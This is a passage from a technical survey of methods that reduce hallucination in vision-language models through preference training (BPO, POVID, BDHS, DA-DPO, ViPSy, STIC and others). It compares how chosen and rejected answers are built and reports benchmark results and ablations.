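| LLaVA-Bench | 63.8 | 71.6 | 71.2 | 74.4 | higher |
| Object HalBench, answers with a false object | 45.9% | 31.9% | 45.2% | 27.3% | lower |
| Object HalBench, false mentions | 23.7% | 15.1% | 21.8% | 12.9% | lower |

The trained 7B model drew level with the original 13B model on MM-Vet and hallucinated considerably less.

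### What causes the gain

Pi and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone to check whether the improvement required the rejected ones. They also tested whether the noise matters by comparing rejected answers that LLaVA generated from the clear image with those it generated from a degraded version. The table gives MM-Vet scores for the 7B model.

| Training | Total | Reading text | Spatial awareness |
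|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 22.9 | 25.7 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 33.3 | 28.4 | 33.1 |
| DPO, rejected answers from the clear image | 32.4 | 21.7 | 28.3 |
| DPO, rejected answers from the degraded image | 34.3 | 23.5 | 28.5 |
| Full BPO | 36.8 | 29.5 | 34.8 |

Fine-tuning alone accounts for 1.6 of the 5.1 points that BPO added to the total. But it accounts for nearly all of the gain in reading text and most of the gain in spatial awareness, so those gains seem to come mostly from the good answers. Rejected answers mattered more for recognition, where the score fell from 37.0 to 35.9 with fine-tuning alone and rose to 41.3 with BPO.

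The 13B model complicates this, because fine-tuning lowered its score for reading text from 29.1 to 27.0, while BPO raised it to 31.6. MM-Vet's scores for single abilities are probably too noisy to show where each gain comes from. The total scores are more consistent, with BPO ahead of fine-tuning by 3.5 points at 7B and 3.1 at 13B. BPO also stayed ahead at every dataset size that Pi and colleagues tried.

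Degrading the image raised the score by 1.9 points, plausibly because LLaVA's ordinary answers are often correct, and training makes those correct answers less likely when they are labelled as rejected. Full BPO scored another 2.5 points higher, presumably because of error injection, though a larger or more varied set of pairs may also have helped.

Pi and colleagues tracked the probabilities of the answers during training. With BPO, the rejected answers became steadily less probable while the probabilities of the chosen ones hardly changed, so BPO seems to work mostly by suppressing wrong answers. With fine-tuning, the good answers became steadily more probable, which Pi and colleagues see as a step towards memorising them.

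These comparisons all use MM-Vet, which tests general ability, so they don't measure how much of the fall in hallucination is due to the rejected answers. The RLHF-V experiments suggest that much of it is. Fine-tuning on GPT-4V's descriptions alone increased hallucination in those experiments, whereas BPO, which also trains on GPT-4V's descriptions, reduced it.

Research on text-only models gives the rejected answers a smaller role. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that better chosen answers consistently improved the result, while better or worse rejected answers changed it little. They also derived the model that DPO would ideally produce. If $\pi_w$ is the distribution of chosen answers and $\pi_l$ that of rejected answers, then

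$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

An answer gains probability if it is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. If the rejected answers come from the reference model and $\beta$ is 1, the rejected-answer distribution $\pi_l$ cancels with the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This leaves the chosen-answer distribution $\pi_w$, so the ideal model only imitates the chosen answers. BPO's results fit this quite well. Using LLaVA's ordinary answers as the rejected ones gave 32.4 on MM-Vet, no better than the 33.3 from imitating the chosen answers directly.

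The formula applies less well to injected errors. Its derivation assumes that the chosen and rejected answers are independent, whereas error injection makes each rejected answer by editing the chosen one. The chosen answers can also vary less when the aim is to describe a particular picture correctly.

### Who wrote the chosen answers

BPO bootstraps only the rejected answers. OpenAI's models generated about two thirds of the chosen ones, with GPT-4V producing the ShareGPT-V captions and the text-only GPT-4 producing the LLaVA-Instruct conversations. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to answer like GPT-4V.

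However, the chosen answers may not need to come from such a strong model. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* tested this on LLaVA-1.6-7B, with 5,000 pairs in each condition. The chosen answers came from either GPT-4V or LLaVA-1.5, which is weaker than the model being trained, and GPT-4 added errors to them to make the rejected answers. Training with LLaVA-1.5's answers led to a slightly higher score on LLaVA-Bench (88.6 against 86.8) and the same amount of hallucination. But GPT-4V had ranked these answers above others to the same question, so they were not typical of LLaVA-1.5.

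### POVID: errors written by GPT-4V

POVID came out a month before BPO and takes a similar approach, with a stronger model adding the errors. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, used 17,000 LLaVA-Instruct answers as the chosen responses and prompted GPT-4V to add errors to them. In descriptions, it added objects that often appear with those in the picture, changed how objects relate to each other, or altered attributes such as colour. For reasoning questions, it corrupted the reasoning and changed the final answer where necessary.

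One photograph shows two men in a small boat with a television on board. GPT-4V's version adds fishing poles and says that one of the men is fishing. Fishing poles are much more common in boats than televisions are, so this is the sort of mistake a model would make if it relied on which objects usually appear together.

After training on these pairs, POVID has a stage that uses noisy images. Here the noise goes into the image itself:

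$$x_k = \sqrt{\bar\xi_k}\; x + \sqrt{1-\bar\xi_k}\;\epsilon$$

where *x* is the original image, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\xi_k$ shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps *k* grows. At $\bar\xi_k = 0.25$, the image has half its original strength and the noise has a weight of about 0.87.

At each position, the model sees the noisy image and the correct answer up to that point, and its most probable next token goes into the rejected answer. The two answers therefore agree except where the loss of visual detail changes the prediction. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a picture with a knife and a plate. After "there are knife and", moderate noise makes "fork" more probable than "plate". With too much noise, the top prediction becomes "pixel", because the model starts to describe the noise. POVID repeats these predictions throughout training, so the errors change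 as the model does.

Zhou and colleagues measured the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mentioned an absent object. It was 66.8% before training, 50.4% after training with only the noisy images, 39.6% with only GPT-4V's errors, and 31.8% with both. Training the same model on VLFeedback, with its GPT-4V ratings, gave 56.3%, and training it on the RLHF-V corrections gave 44.6%. These figures are somewhat uncertain because POVID's published scores conflict in places.

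*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* also compared injected errors with ranked answers on the same questions. It kept the chosen answers from 5,000 VLFeedback pairs and replaced each rejected answer with a corrupted copy of the chosen one. Scores rose from 3.00 to 3.33 on a version of MMHal-Bench whose judge is given the image, and from 83.1 to 86.7 on LLaVA-Bench. The MM-Vet score fell from 43.2 to 38.0, so the corrupted answers reduced hallucination but weakened some other abilities.

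A model trained on injected errors may also learn to recognise edited text instead of checking the picture. The same researchers trained a reward model, based on LLaVA-1.6, on POVID's pairs. It picked the right answer in 99% of unseen POVID pairs but in only 34% of RLHF-V pairs. The edited answer is the worse one in POVID but the better one in RLHF-V, where people corrected a model's mistakes. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned to prefer unedited answers, which would explain why it scored below the 50% expected from guessing. When they used a POVID-based reward model for reinforcement learning, the answers of the model being trained collapsed.

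### Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling

The project also produced its own method, Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling (BDHS), to fix two faults in POVID's noisy-image stage. The right amount of noise varies from image to image, and choosing a replacement for each token separately can produce nonsense, such as a noun phrase with only one word changed. The model would rarely write such a phrase, so training it to reject one teaches it little.

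BDHS hides most of the image instead of adding noise. The encoder divides the image into pieces, and BDHS hides each one independently with 99% probability, so the model can use only about one piece in a hundred. These visible pieces keep the model's guesses fairly realistic.

BDHS builds the rejected answer from the chosen one by cutting each sentence at a random point, keeping the beginning, and having the model finish it with most of the image hidden. If the chosen answer is "A man in a red jacket is riding a bicycle", the model might receive "A man in a red jacket is" and continue with "walking a dog". The next sentence again starts from the correct text, so a mistake in one sentence does not carry over into the rest. For answers that begin with yes or no, BDHS swaps that word for its opposite half the time.

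Some of the new sentences will mean the same as the originals, so a separate small model measures how similar the two answers are in meaning. If the similarity exceeds 0.97, BDHS tries again. After five failed attempts, the vision-language model writes the answer without any of the original text.

The next table compares sources of rejected answers for LLaVA-1.6-7B. All versions use the same 5,000 images and chosen answers. The last column gives the share of objects in COCO images that the model's descriptions mention. Higher scores are better in every column.

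| Source of rejected answers | POPE | MMHal-Bench, judge sees the image | LLaVA-Bench | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1% |
| GPT-4V | 88.2 | 2.93 | 81.9 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4V and POVID's noisy images | 88.3 | 2.64 | 80.2 | 69.4% |
| BDHS, written before training | 88.8 | 2.71 | 86.3 | 75.6% |
| BDHS, written during training | 88.8 | 2.99 | 85.0 | 74.1% |

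Training on BDHS's errors worked as well as or better than training on GPT-4V's on most of these tests, and BDHS needs no outside model to write them. Writing the errors before training led to fuller descriptions but did not improve the MMHal-Bench score. Writing them during training did improve it, presumably because the errors then reflected the model's weaknesses as they changed.

POVID's noisy images made the results worse here, contrary to what Zhou and colleagues found with LLaVA-1.5. The nonsensical replacements may be the cause, or the noise may work better with the older model. Within BDHS, hiding parts of the image also worked better than adding noise, which gave an MMHal-Bench score of only 2.48.

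### The dispute over easy pairs

Many injected errors are obvious. Pi and colleagues consider a clear gap in quality an advantage, because even a human label is close to random when the two answers are equally good.

One objection is that a model gains little from pairs it can already tell apart. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DA-DPO* using BPO's data. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with ordinary DPO on 90% of the pairs and tracked its progress on the remaining 10%, sorted into four groups by difficulty. DPO's implicit reward stayed lower for hard pairs than for easy ones throughout training, and they concluded that the model overfits to the easy pairs.

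They estimate difficulty with two existing models. CLIP measures how well each answer matches the image, and LLaVA measures how probable each answer is. A large gap in favour of the chosen answer means that the pair is easy. CLIP was better at picking the chosen answer for captions and LLaVA for questions, so DA-DPO combines the two gaps, giving more weight to whichever model is more accurate on the dataset. After rescaling the gaps to values $\hat c$ and $\hat m$ between 0 and 1, it computes

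$$\hat\beta = 1 + w_c\,\hat c + w_m\,\hat m, \qquad w_c + w_m = 1$$

and multiplies the usual $\beta$ by this factor. The hardest pairs have a factor near 1 and the easiest a factor near 2.

DA-DPO uses a larger $\beta$ for easy pairs, so the model learns them quickly and they then have little further influence. With Qiu and colleagues' setting of $\beta = 0.2$, the effective value runs from 0.2 for the hardest pairs to 0.4 for the easiest. The size of a pair's update is proportional to $b\,\sigma(-b\Delta)$, where *b* is the effective value and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two log-ratios. At the start $\Delta$ is 0, so the easiest pairs have twice the influence of the hardest. When $\Delta$ reaches about 4.4 for both, their influence is equal, and at 10 the easiest pairs have less than a third of the influence of the hardest. MM-RLHF also uses a larger $\beta$ for clear-cut pairs,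 but with the stated aim of giving them more influence.

Qiu and colleagues retested the 7B model that Pi and colleagues had released. GQA tests reasoning about everyday scenes, and SEED-Bench is a broad multiple-choice test.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench, answers with a false object (lower is better) | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination (lower is better) | GQA (higher is better) | SEED-Bench (higher is better) |
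|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 54.7% | 36.4% | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| Released BPO model | 43.3% | 35.7% | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| DA-DPO on the same dataset | 39.7% | 28.0% | 59.8 | 64.8 |

BPO's damage to general ability is surprising because its own tests had shown only improvements. However, the comparison overstates the benefit of reweighting. Pi and colleagues trained for two passes through the data and Qiu and colleagues for one, with different LoRA settings. For the 13B model, where Qiu and colleagues appear to have trained both versions themselves, ordinary DPO lowered the GQA score only from 63.0 to 60.9, and DA-DPO lowered it to 61.5. The SEED-Bench results support them better, falling from 67.5 to 53.5 with ordinary DPO and to 61.4 with DA-DPO. GQA also expects very short answers, so a model that has learned to write at length could lose points without getting worse at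 interpreting images.

Deleting easy pairs did not work as well. Removing 10%, 25% or 50% of them left SEED-Bench scores between 50 and 52, below even the released BPO model's. But on Object HalBench, removing a quarter of the pairs lowered the share of answers with a false object to 38.3%, about as low as with DA-DPO. Easy pairs seem to help preserve general ability even if they do little to reduce hallucination.

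Qiu and colleagues also split BPO's data into four equal parts by difficulty and trained a separate model on each. With CLIP's estimate of difficulty, the share of answers with a false object rose from 41.3% for the hardest quarter to 43.0%, 51.0% and then 52.7% for the easiest, which is hardly better than no training. With LLaVA's estimate, the second-hardest quarter did best and there was no steady trend. They also found that some of the hardest pairs have a "rejected" answer that is actually correct, which supports Pi and colleagues' worry about unreliable labels.

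Research on text-only models mostly favours pairs with a clear gap between the two answers. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) split a text dataset by the difference in ratings within each pair, and training on the pairs with larger differences gave better results. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) likewise found that very difficult pairs do harm, although larger models can benefit from harder ones. These findings do not necessarily contradict DA-DPO. A small gap in ratings often means that the rater had no firm preference, whereas a small gap made by adding an error to an answer can mean that the error is subtle, and subtle errors are the ones a model most needs to learn to avoid.

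He, Chen and colleagues (2024) take a middle way in *Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations*, starting with easy pairs and moving on to harder ones. They break a model's answers into single statements and collect alternatives by asking the model about each topic several times, for instance what time Big Ben shows. A model then rates how likely each alternative is to be true. Early pairs combine the best-rated statements in one answer and the worst-rated in the other, while later pairs use false statements that look increasingly plausible. All the alternatives come from the model in training, because He and colleagues think errors written by GPT-4V may differ from the model's own.

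### Provoking errors with altered and synthetic images

*HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, February 2026) produces subtle errors with fairly reliable labels by altering photographs. It uses an object detector to find an object, such as the sink in a photograph of a bathroom, and covers the sink until the detector no longer finds it. The model then describes the altered picture ten times. If at least five descriptions mention a sink, the picture goes into the training set, because it reliably provokes a mistake based on what bathrooms usually contain.

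The model also writes both answers of each pair. Yang and colleagues have it describe the altered picture sentence by sentence and look for two descriptions that begin identically and then diverge. In one, the next sentence mentions only objects that the detector can find, and in the other it mentions at least one that the detector cannot. The pair is hard to tell apart from style or length, and its label depends on a check of particular objects, not on an overall impression. (Other methods put altered images into the loss itself.)

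With this training, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's Object HalBench answers that mention an object not in the image fell from 52.7% to 4.0%, compared with 33.4% for POVID. The MM-Vet score rose from 31.0 to 33.8, while VQAv2 accuracy fell from 78.5% to 77.8%. Part of the advantage on Object HalBench arises because the covered objects belong to the same 80 COCO categories that the benchmark counts.

Yang and colleagues also built a test from about 800 altered pictures that misled several models. The original LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned the missing object in 68.6% of its descriptions, compared with 18.8% for the trained model. When asked directly whether the object was there, the original model wrongly said yes 52.2% of the time and the trained model 28.1%. Training on descriptions evidently carries over only partly to direct questions.

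*When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) provokes errors through the text instead. The model first describes the image. The method then replaces one sentence, usually a late one, with an opening that claims an absent object is present, and the model continues from there. Because the model writes the rest of the passage itself, the text stays fluent despite the deliberate error. The dataset covers 27,400 images and more than 100,000 questions for each of two models.

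Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, give up injecting errors altogether. They argue that edited answers stray too far from what the model would write, while the model's unaided answers make too little use of the image. Their method, ViPSy, works in these steps:

1. The model in training writes several captions of a photograph.
2. An image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, draws a new picture from each caption.
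3. A larger vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares each new picture with the photograph and lists the objects they share. It combines the lists into a single visual cue.
4. The model in training describes the photograph eight times with the help of this cue.
5. The larger model picks the description that fits the photograph best and the one that fits it worst, and these become the chosen and rejected answers.

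In one example, both descriptions use the same cue about a bicycle. The chosen description correctly places the bicycle on the left, while the rejected one puts it on the right and adds a second. DPO training uses only the original photograph and question as input, so the finished model does not need the cue or the generated pictures.

On Object HalBench, ViPSy lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers that mention an object not in the image from 51.3% to 4.0%, compared with 31.6% for POVID. The share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell from 36.8% to 9.6%. The main comparison leaves out AMBER's Cover score, so some of these reductions could come from the model saying less. But its score also rose from 33.4 to 35.4 on MMStar, where shorter descriptions would not help.

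Most of the improvement came from letting a capable judge choose among the model's own answers, and less came from the visual cue the method is named after. Nam and Jeong average five error rates from Object HalBench and AMBER. This average fell from 25.2 for the original model to 7.1 when the model wrote its descriptions without a cue, and to 3.7 when it wrote them with one.

Using other models' answers was much less effective. When GPT-5 mini wrote the descriptions with the same cue, the average fell only to 15.6, and with Qwen2.5-VL-72B it fell to 11.2. This is probably because both models are far more capable than LLaVA-1.5, and their answers differ too much from what it would write. The choice of judge mattered little, since GPT-5 mini agreed with 95.8% of the selections made by Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

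This training reduces errors less in newer models. ViPSy reduced the average error rate by 14% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (from 9.5 to 8.2) and by 22% for InternVL3.5-8B (from 8.7 to 6.8), compared with 85% for the older LLaVA-1.5-7B.

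## Self-training on images without labels

BPO and POVID deliberately elicit the rejected answers but still need an existing dataset for the chosen ones. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension*, had the model write both, so their method, STIC, needs only a collection of images to make preference pairs. It needs no judge, because the way the model writes each answer determines in advance which one is preferred.

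A month before STIC, *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (2024) introduced SeVa, a similar method that pairs a model's answer to an image with its answer to a distorted copy. STIC adds a second stage of training and prompts designed to make one answer better and the other worse.

### How STIC makes its pairs

Deng, Lu and colleagues took 6,000 random images from COCO and ignored the labels. Each image goes through three steps:

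1. The model describes the image in response to a long, careful prompt, which asks about the main subjects, the setting, the mood, the colours and any meaningful details. This description becomes the chosen answer.
2. The model writes a second description, which becomes the rejected answer. Half the time it sees the original image with one of eight misleading prompts, such as "Describe the image with imaginative objects that may exist in the scene." Otherwise it gets an ordinary request, but with a copy of the image that has distorted colours or a lower resolution.
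3. Both descriptions go into the training set under an ordinary request, such as "Explain what is depicted in the photograph."

Because of the third step, the careful prompt never appears in training. The model learns to answer a plain request the way it had answered the careful one, so STIC works partly by training the effect of a good prompt into the model.

For a photograph of a skier in mid-air, the chosen description gives the skier a blue and yellow jacket. The model added snow-laden trees and two fluffy clouds when given a misleading prompt, and described a purple jacket and a purple sky when the photograph's colours were distorted.

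Other pairs are less convincing. For a blurred photograph of a child with a birthday cake, the rejected description mentions "a person, likely a child" and an indistinct background. This is vague but not false, so the pair rewards detail more than accuracy. For a picture of wine glasses on a table, the rejected answer invites the reader to imagine things "just out of frame" and gives a numbered list of them. A model could learn to avoid that style without relying more on the image.

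Nobody checks the chosen descriptions either, so if the careful prompt produces a hallucination, training makes it more probable. Deng, Lu and colleagues assume only that the careful prompt gives the better description with high probability. They acknowledge that such pairs may not be enough for tasks that depend on fine detail.

### The loss and the second stage

STIC adds one term to the DPO loss. With $\rho$ as the log-ratio defined earlier,

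$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w) - \beta\,\rho(y_l)\big) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The extra term shrinks only when the chosen answer becomes more probable, which DPO alone does not guarantee.

The extra term has little influence because Deng, Lu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1/1024. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the DPO part at first pushes up the chosen answer's log-probability with a weight of 0.05, and the extra term adds about 0.001. The two weights become equal only when the margin between the answers reaches about 4.6, by which point the pair contributes little to the DPO gradient. Their ablations do not include training without the term, so its contribution is unknown. *Beyond Human Data* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2025) later combined DPO with a similar term that raises the probability of the model's own image descriptions.

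The second stage is supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 random examples reused from LLaVA's training data. The model describes each image, and the description goes before the original question, while the answer stays the same. The model then trains on these examples for one pass, which gives it practice answering questions with its own description in the prompt.

The model can do the same at test time. It first writes a description, then receives it with the image and the question. Deng, Lu and colleagues call this "describe and respond".

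In one example, a user showed the model a petrol station sign and asked how many gallons of supreme petrol $50 would buy. The original model answered 3.65, the price per gallon in dollars. The trained model divided 50 by 3.65 and gave the correct answer, about 13.69.

### Results

Four of the tests are new here. ScienceQA has questions about science, TextVQA about text in photographs, and ChartQA about charts, while MathVista tests mathematical reasoning with images. Higher scores are better on every test. LLaVA-1.6 is the successor to LLaVA-1.5, and the version here uses the language model Mistral 7B.

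| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | With STIC | LLaVA-1.6-7B | With STIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 66.8 | 69.5 | 68.9 | 75.3 |
| TextVQA | 58.2 | 61.4 | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| ChartQA | 6.3 | 6.6 | 36.4 | 41.5 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 65.4 | 68.9 | 77.3 | 79.2 |
| MMBench | 64.3 | 65.3 | 63.7 | 67.8 |
| MM-Vet | 31.1 | 32.6 | 42.2 | 45.0 |
| MathVista | 25.1 | 27.2 | 34.6 | 37.0 |

Deng, Lu and colleagues report that the average rose from 54.7 to 58.7 for LLaVA-1.6 but only from 45.3 to 47.0 for LLaVA-1.5 (though the individual scores after training average 47.4). They suggest that more capable models may be better at improving themselves.

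However, their gains were smaller with a larger model. LLaVA-1.6-13B gained 1.1 points on LLaVA-Bench, 1.6 on MM-Vet and 1.7 on MMBench, compared with 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 for the 7B model. The survey *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that relative gains usually shrink as the starting model gets stronger, though they also become more consistent across tests.

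On LLaVA-1.5, STIC scored 0.2 to 0.8 points higher than POVID on all four tests with results for both. It used 5,000 labelled examples, compared with POVID's 17,000, and did not need the errors GPT-4V wrote for POVID.

None of the seven tests is designed to measure hallucination. *Improving Large Vision and Language Models* (Hernandez, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists a POPE score of 85.8 for LLaVA-1.5-7B with STIC, compared with 85.9 for the original model. It also lists a smaller gain on ScienceQA, from 66.8 to 67.4. SeVa scores about the same as STIC or higher on most of the tests in the paper's table, including 37.2 against 32.6 on MM-Vet, so STIC's added complexity has no obvious advantage over simply distorting the image.

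### How much each stage contributes

The main reported gain of four points is the difference between the trained model when it describes the image first and the original model when it answers directly. Deng, Lu and colleagues also used LLaVA-1.6 to test the trained model answering directly and the original model describing the image first.

| Model | Describes the image first | ScienceQA | TextVQA | MMBench | Average of all seven tests |
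|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.7 | 54.8 |
| Original | yes | 69.9 | 56.6 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| With STIC | no | 72.5 | 63.4 | 68.7 | 57.6 |
| With STIC | yes | 75.3 | 65.2 | 67.8 | 58.7 |

Training alone therefore raises the average by 2.8 points, and describing the image first adds another 1.1. Without training, describing the image first lowers the average by 2.3 points. Most of that drop comes from MMBench, where the score fell by 13 points. On the other six tests, the average fell by about half a point.

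The wording of the request explains much of the fall on MMBench. When the original model described the image in response to the careful prompt from stage one, it scored 60.9 on MMBench instead of 50.7. With the same prompt, it scored 79.1 on LLaVA-Bench, almost matching the fully trained model's 79.2. The trained model stayed ahead by 6.9 points on MMBench and 2.1 points on MM-Vet.

*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) found a similar interaction between training and describing first. It tested a vision-language model trained on its own failures on a task outside that training, matching two captions to two images. The original model described both images before answering and got both captions right 74.3% of the time. After training, it answered with a single word and its accuracy fell to 49.6%. Asking the trained model to describe each image first recovered about 11 points on average, while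 asking the original model to do so slightly lowered its accuracy, to 72.5%. Describing first helped the trained model because it restored a step that training had removed. STIC's second stage trains the model directly to use descriptions, which may explain why describing first helps that model only after training.

Deng, Lu and colleagues break the gain down by stage only for ScienceQA. The score rose from 68.9 to 70.0 after the preference stage, which uses preference pairs from unlabelled images, to 72.5 after the second stage, which relies on labelled answers, and to 75.3 when the model also described the image first. The preference stage therefore accounts for 1.1 of the 6.4 points gained.

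This probably understates the preference stage's contribution a little, since better descriptions could also help in the later steps. There is no experiment that applies only the second stage to the original model, so we can't tell how much of the later gain depends on the preference training.

Another ablation concerns the rejected answers. Deng, Lu and colleagues replaced the preference stage with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen descriptions.

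| Training | ScienceQA | TextVQA | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9 | 60.3 | 77.3 |
| Chosen answers only | 71.8 | 63.7 | 76.7 |
| Full STIC | 75.3 | 65.2 | 79.2 |

Leaving out the rejected answers lowers the score by 2.5 points on average across the three tests. On ScienceQA it lowers the score by 3.5 points, more than the whole preference stage added in the breakdown by stage. Either the stages reinforce each other, or the version with only chosen answers was at a disadvantage in the test. The full STIC scores use describe and respond, and the paper does not specify whether the other version also described the images first. If it did not, the fair comparison is with the trained model's direct answers, and the rejected answers add only 0.7 points on average.

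Separate evidence suggests that a model gains little from training on its own ordinary descriptions. *Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference with Margin-Based Reward Adjustment* (2025) fine-tuned the same version of LLaVA-1.6 on about 23,000 of its own captions. Scores fell slightly on some tests when the model wrote the captions by always choosing the most probable next token, but improved when the captions came from a guided search that kept the better continuations. Self-training seems to need answers that are better than the model's usual ones, or worse answers to contrast with the usual ones.

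More pairs also helped. STIC's gain on LLaVA-Bench rose from 1.9 points with 6,000 images to 3.1 with 12,000, and a run added in the published version of the paper gained 3.9 with 30,000. Gains tended to be larger on tests whose images resemble COCO's, and more varied training images raised some scores further.

### What STIC still borrows

The images in the preference stage have no labels, but GPT-4, a stronger model, drafted both the careful and the misleading prompts. People then filtered the careful prompts and tested them on COCO images to make sure that LLaVA's descriptions were relevant and well organised.

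Deng, Lu and colleagues compared GPT-4's careful prompt with one written by Llama-3 8B, a much smaller model, using describe and respond on the untrained LLaVA-1.6. GPT-4's prompt scored higher on LLaVA-Bench (79.1 against 77.2), MM-Vet (42.9 against 40.0) and MMBench (60.9 against 60.1). Still, a developer has to write such a prompt only once, whereas labels from GPT-4V cost money for every image.

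The second stage relies more on outside supervision, because it trains on reference answers from LLaVA's fine-tuning data, some of which GPT-4 wrote. The model had already trained on these answers, so STIC adds no new labels. But a model without such a dataset could complete only the first stage, which accounted for the smaller part of the improvement on ScienceQA.

STIC saves little money on 6,000 images. Deng, Lu and colleagues estimate that GPT-4V would cost about $200 to describe them, while STIC takes about six hours on four A6000 GPUs. The method would save more with millions of images, and it would also help developers who cannot send their images to an outside company.

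### Controlling the amount of hallucination

STIC cannot detect a pair whose "rejected" answer is the better one. Deng, Wang and colleagues note that slightly distorted inputs sometimes produce better answers than clean ones. In *Efficient Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) added a check for such pairs that takes little compute. They call their method judge-free because no vision-language model compares the answers, though CLIP does score them.

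They also control how much the model hallucinates. At each position, the model computes two sets of probabilities for the next token, one with the image ($t_c$) and one without it ($t_u$). It then samples from a mixture:

$$t = (1-h)\,t_c + h\,t_u$$

The hallucination ratio *h*, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the model's prediction without the image. Suppose a description has reached "The man is holding", and the model considers "an umbrella" 70% probable with the image and 10% without it, while "a phone" is 10% probable with the image and 50% without it. The umbrella leads by 58% to 18% at *h* = 0.2, but the phone leads by 38% to 28% at *h* = 0.7. Predicting without the image produces plausible guesses that word statistics favour, so no one has to design misleading prompts or choose how to distort the image.

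The method builds its training set as follows:

1. The model describes each image twice with different values of *h*. The description with the lower value starts out as the chosen answer.
2. CLIP measures how well each sentence matches the image, and the method averages the scores over each description. Working by sentence is necessary because CLIP can read only 77 tokens at a time.
3. If the rejected description has the higher average, the two swap places.
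4. The method sorts the pairs by the difference between their CLIP scores and keeps those within a certain range for DPO training.

Deng, Zhao and colleagues generated 100,000 pairs with LLaVA-1.5-13B and sorted them into ten groups of 10,000. They trained a separate model on each group and found that moderate differences generally worked best, which doesn't fully support either side of the dispute over easy pairs. Discarding pairs that CLIP ranked in the opposite order improved the results, and swapping their labels improved them further. It also helped to draw *h* from a bell curve around 0.5 rather than fix it.

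The share of Object HalBench answers that mentioned a false object fell from 51.6% to 9.4%, and the share of object mentions that were false fell from 24.6% to 5.1%. Both final figures are less than half of BPO's for a model of the same size. To check whether the model was just saying less, Deng, Zhao and colleagues collected 150 difficult images, including cartoons, documents and scenes that defy common sense, and GPT-4o graded the model's descriptions from 1 to 10. Accuracy rose from 6.6 to 7.74 and completeness from 6.56 to 7.78, so the model did not become more accurate by leaving things out.

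These results may somewhat overstate the model's performance, because the researchers used the same tests to compare the ten groups and to produce the final scores. Both tests also cover only image description, the task the model trained on, so they would not reveal the kind of damage to general ability that Qiu and colleagues found in the released BPO model.

The method saves compute because its checker, CLIP, is far smaller than a vision-language model. One processor was enough to generate and check the data, while DPO training took eight A100s. However, the model computes each token's probabilities twice, and each training run used only a tenth of the pairs. CLIP may also miss the same visual details as LLaVA, since both use the same image encoder.

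### Later work on unlabelled images

Neither method's results show whether its gains exceed those from longer training on more images. *Towards Self-Refinement of Vision-Language Models with Triangular Consistency* (2025) controls for this by training a version of LLaVA-1.5 on a million of the model's own plain, unfiltered captions, with the same images and training schedule as the paper's proposed method.

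Since late 2025, several projects have trained models on questions instead of descriptions, using reinforcement learning instead of DPO. *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model in two roles, to write questions about unlabelled images and to answer them. It reports better reasoning and fewer hallucinations with the newer models Qwen2.5-VL and MiMo-VL. *EvoLMM* (2025) uses similar roles for mathematical questions and rewards answers that agree with the model's other answers to the same question.

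Training a model on its own majority answer is risky, because the model can make the same mistake repeatedly. In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), people checked 500 machine-written questions. The majority answer was wrong for 24%, and a model acting as judge was wrong for 18%. The paper's method instead computes answers from visual facts that it has checked individually, and it outperformed the strongest earlier self-training method at all three model sizes tested.

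*MM-Zero* (2026) also uses no existing image collection. The model creates its own training images, starting with simple scenes and moving to more complex ones, and its scores still improved on a range of vision-language tests.

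## Models that rank their own answers

In STIC, the prompt and the state of the image determine which answer is preferred before the model writes either one. A model can instead generate answers normally and rank them afterwards. The preference signal then depends on what the answers contain, but a model that hallucinates a bench may well judge its own answer mentioning the bench to be correct.

### Self-rewarding text models

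The approach comes from text-only models. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama 2 70B both to follow instructions and to judge answers. They began with supervised fine-tuning on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. They then ran this loop twice:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new instructions.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each instruction.
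3. The same model marks each answer out of five, adding a point for each of five criteria, such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times and takes the average.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest marks become a preference pair for DPO. Ties drop out.

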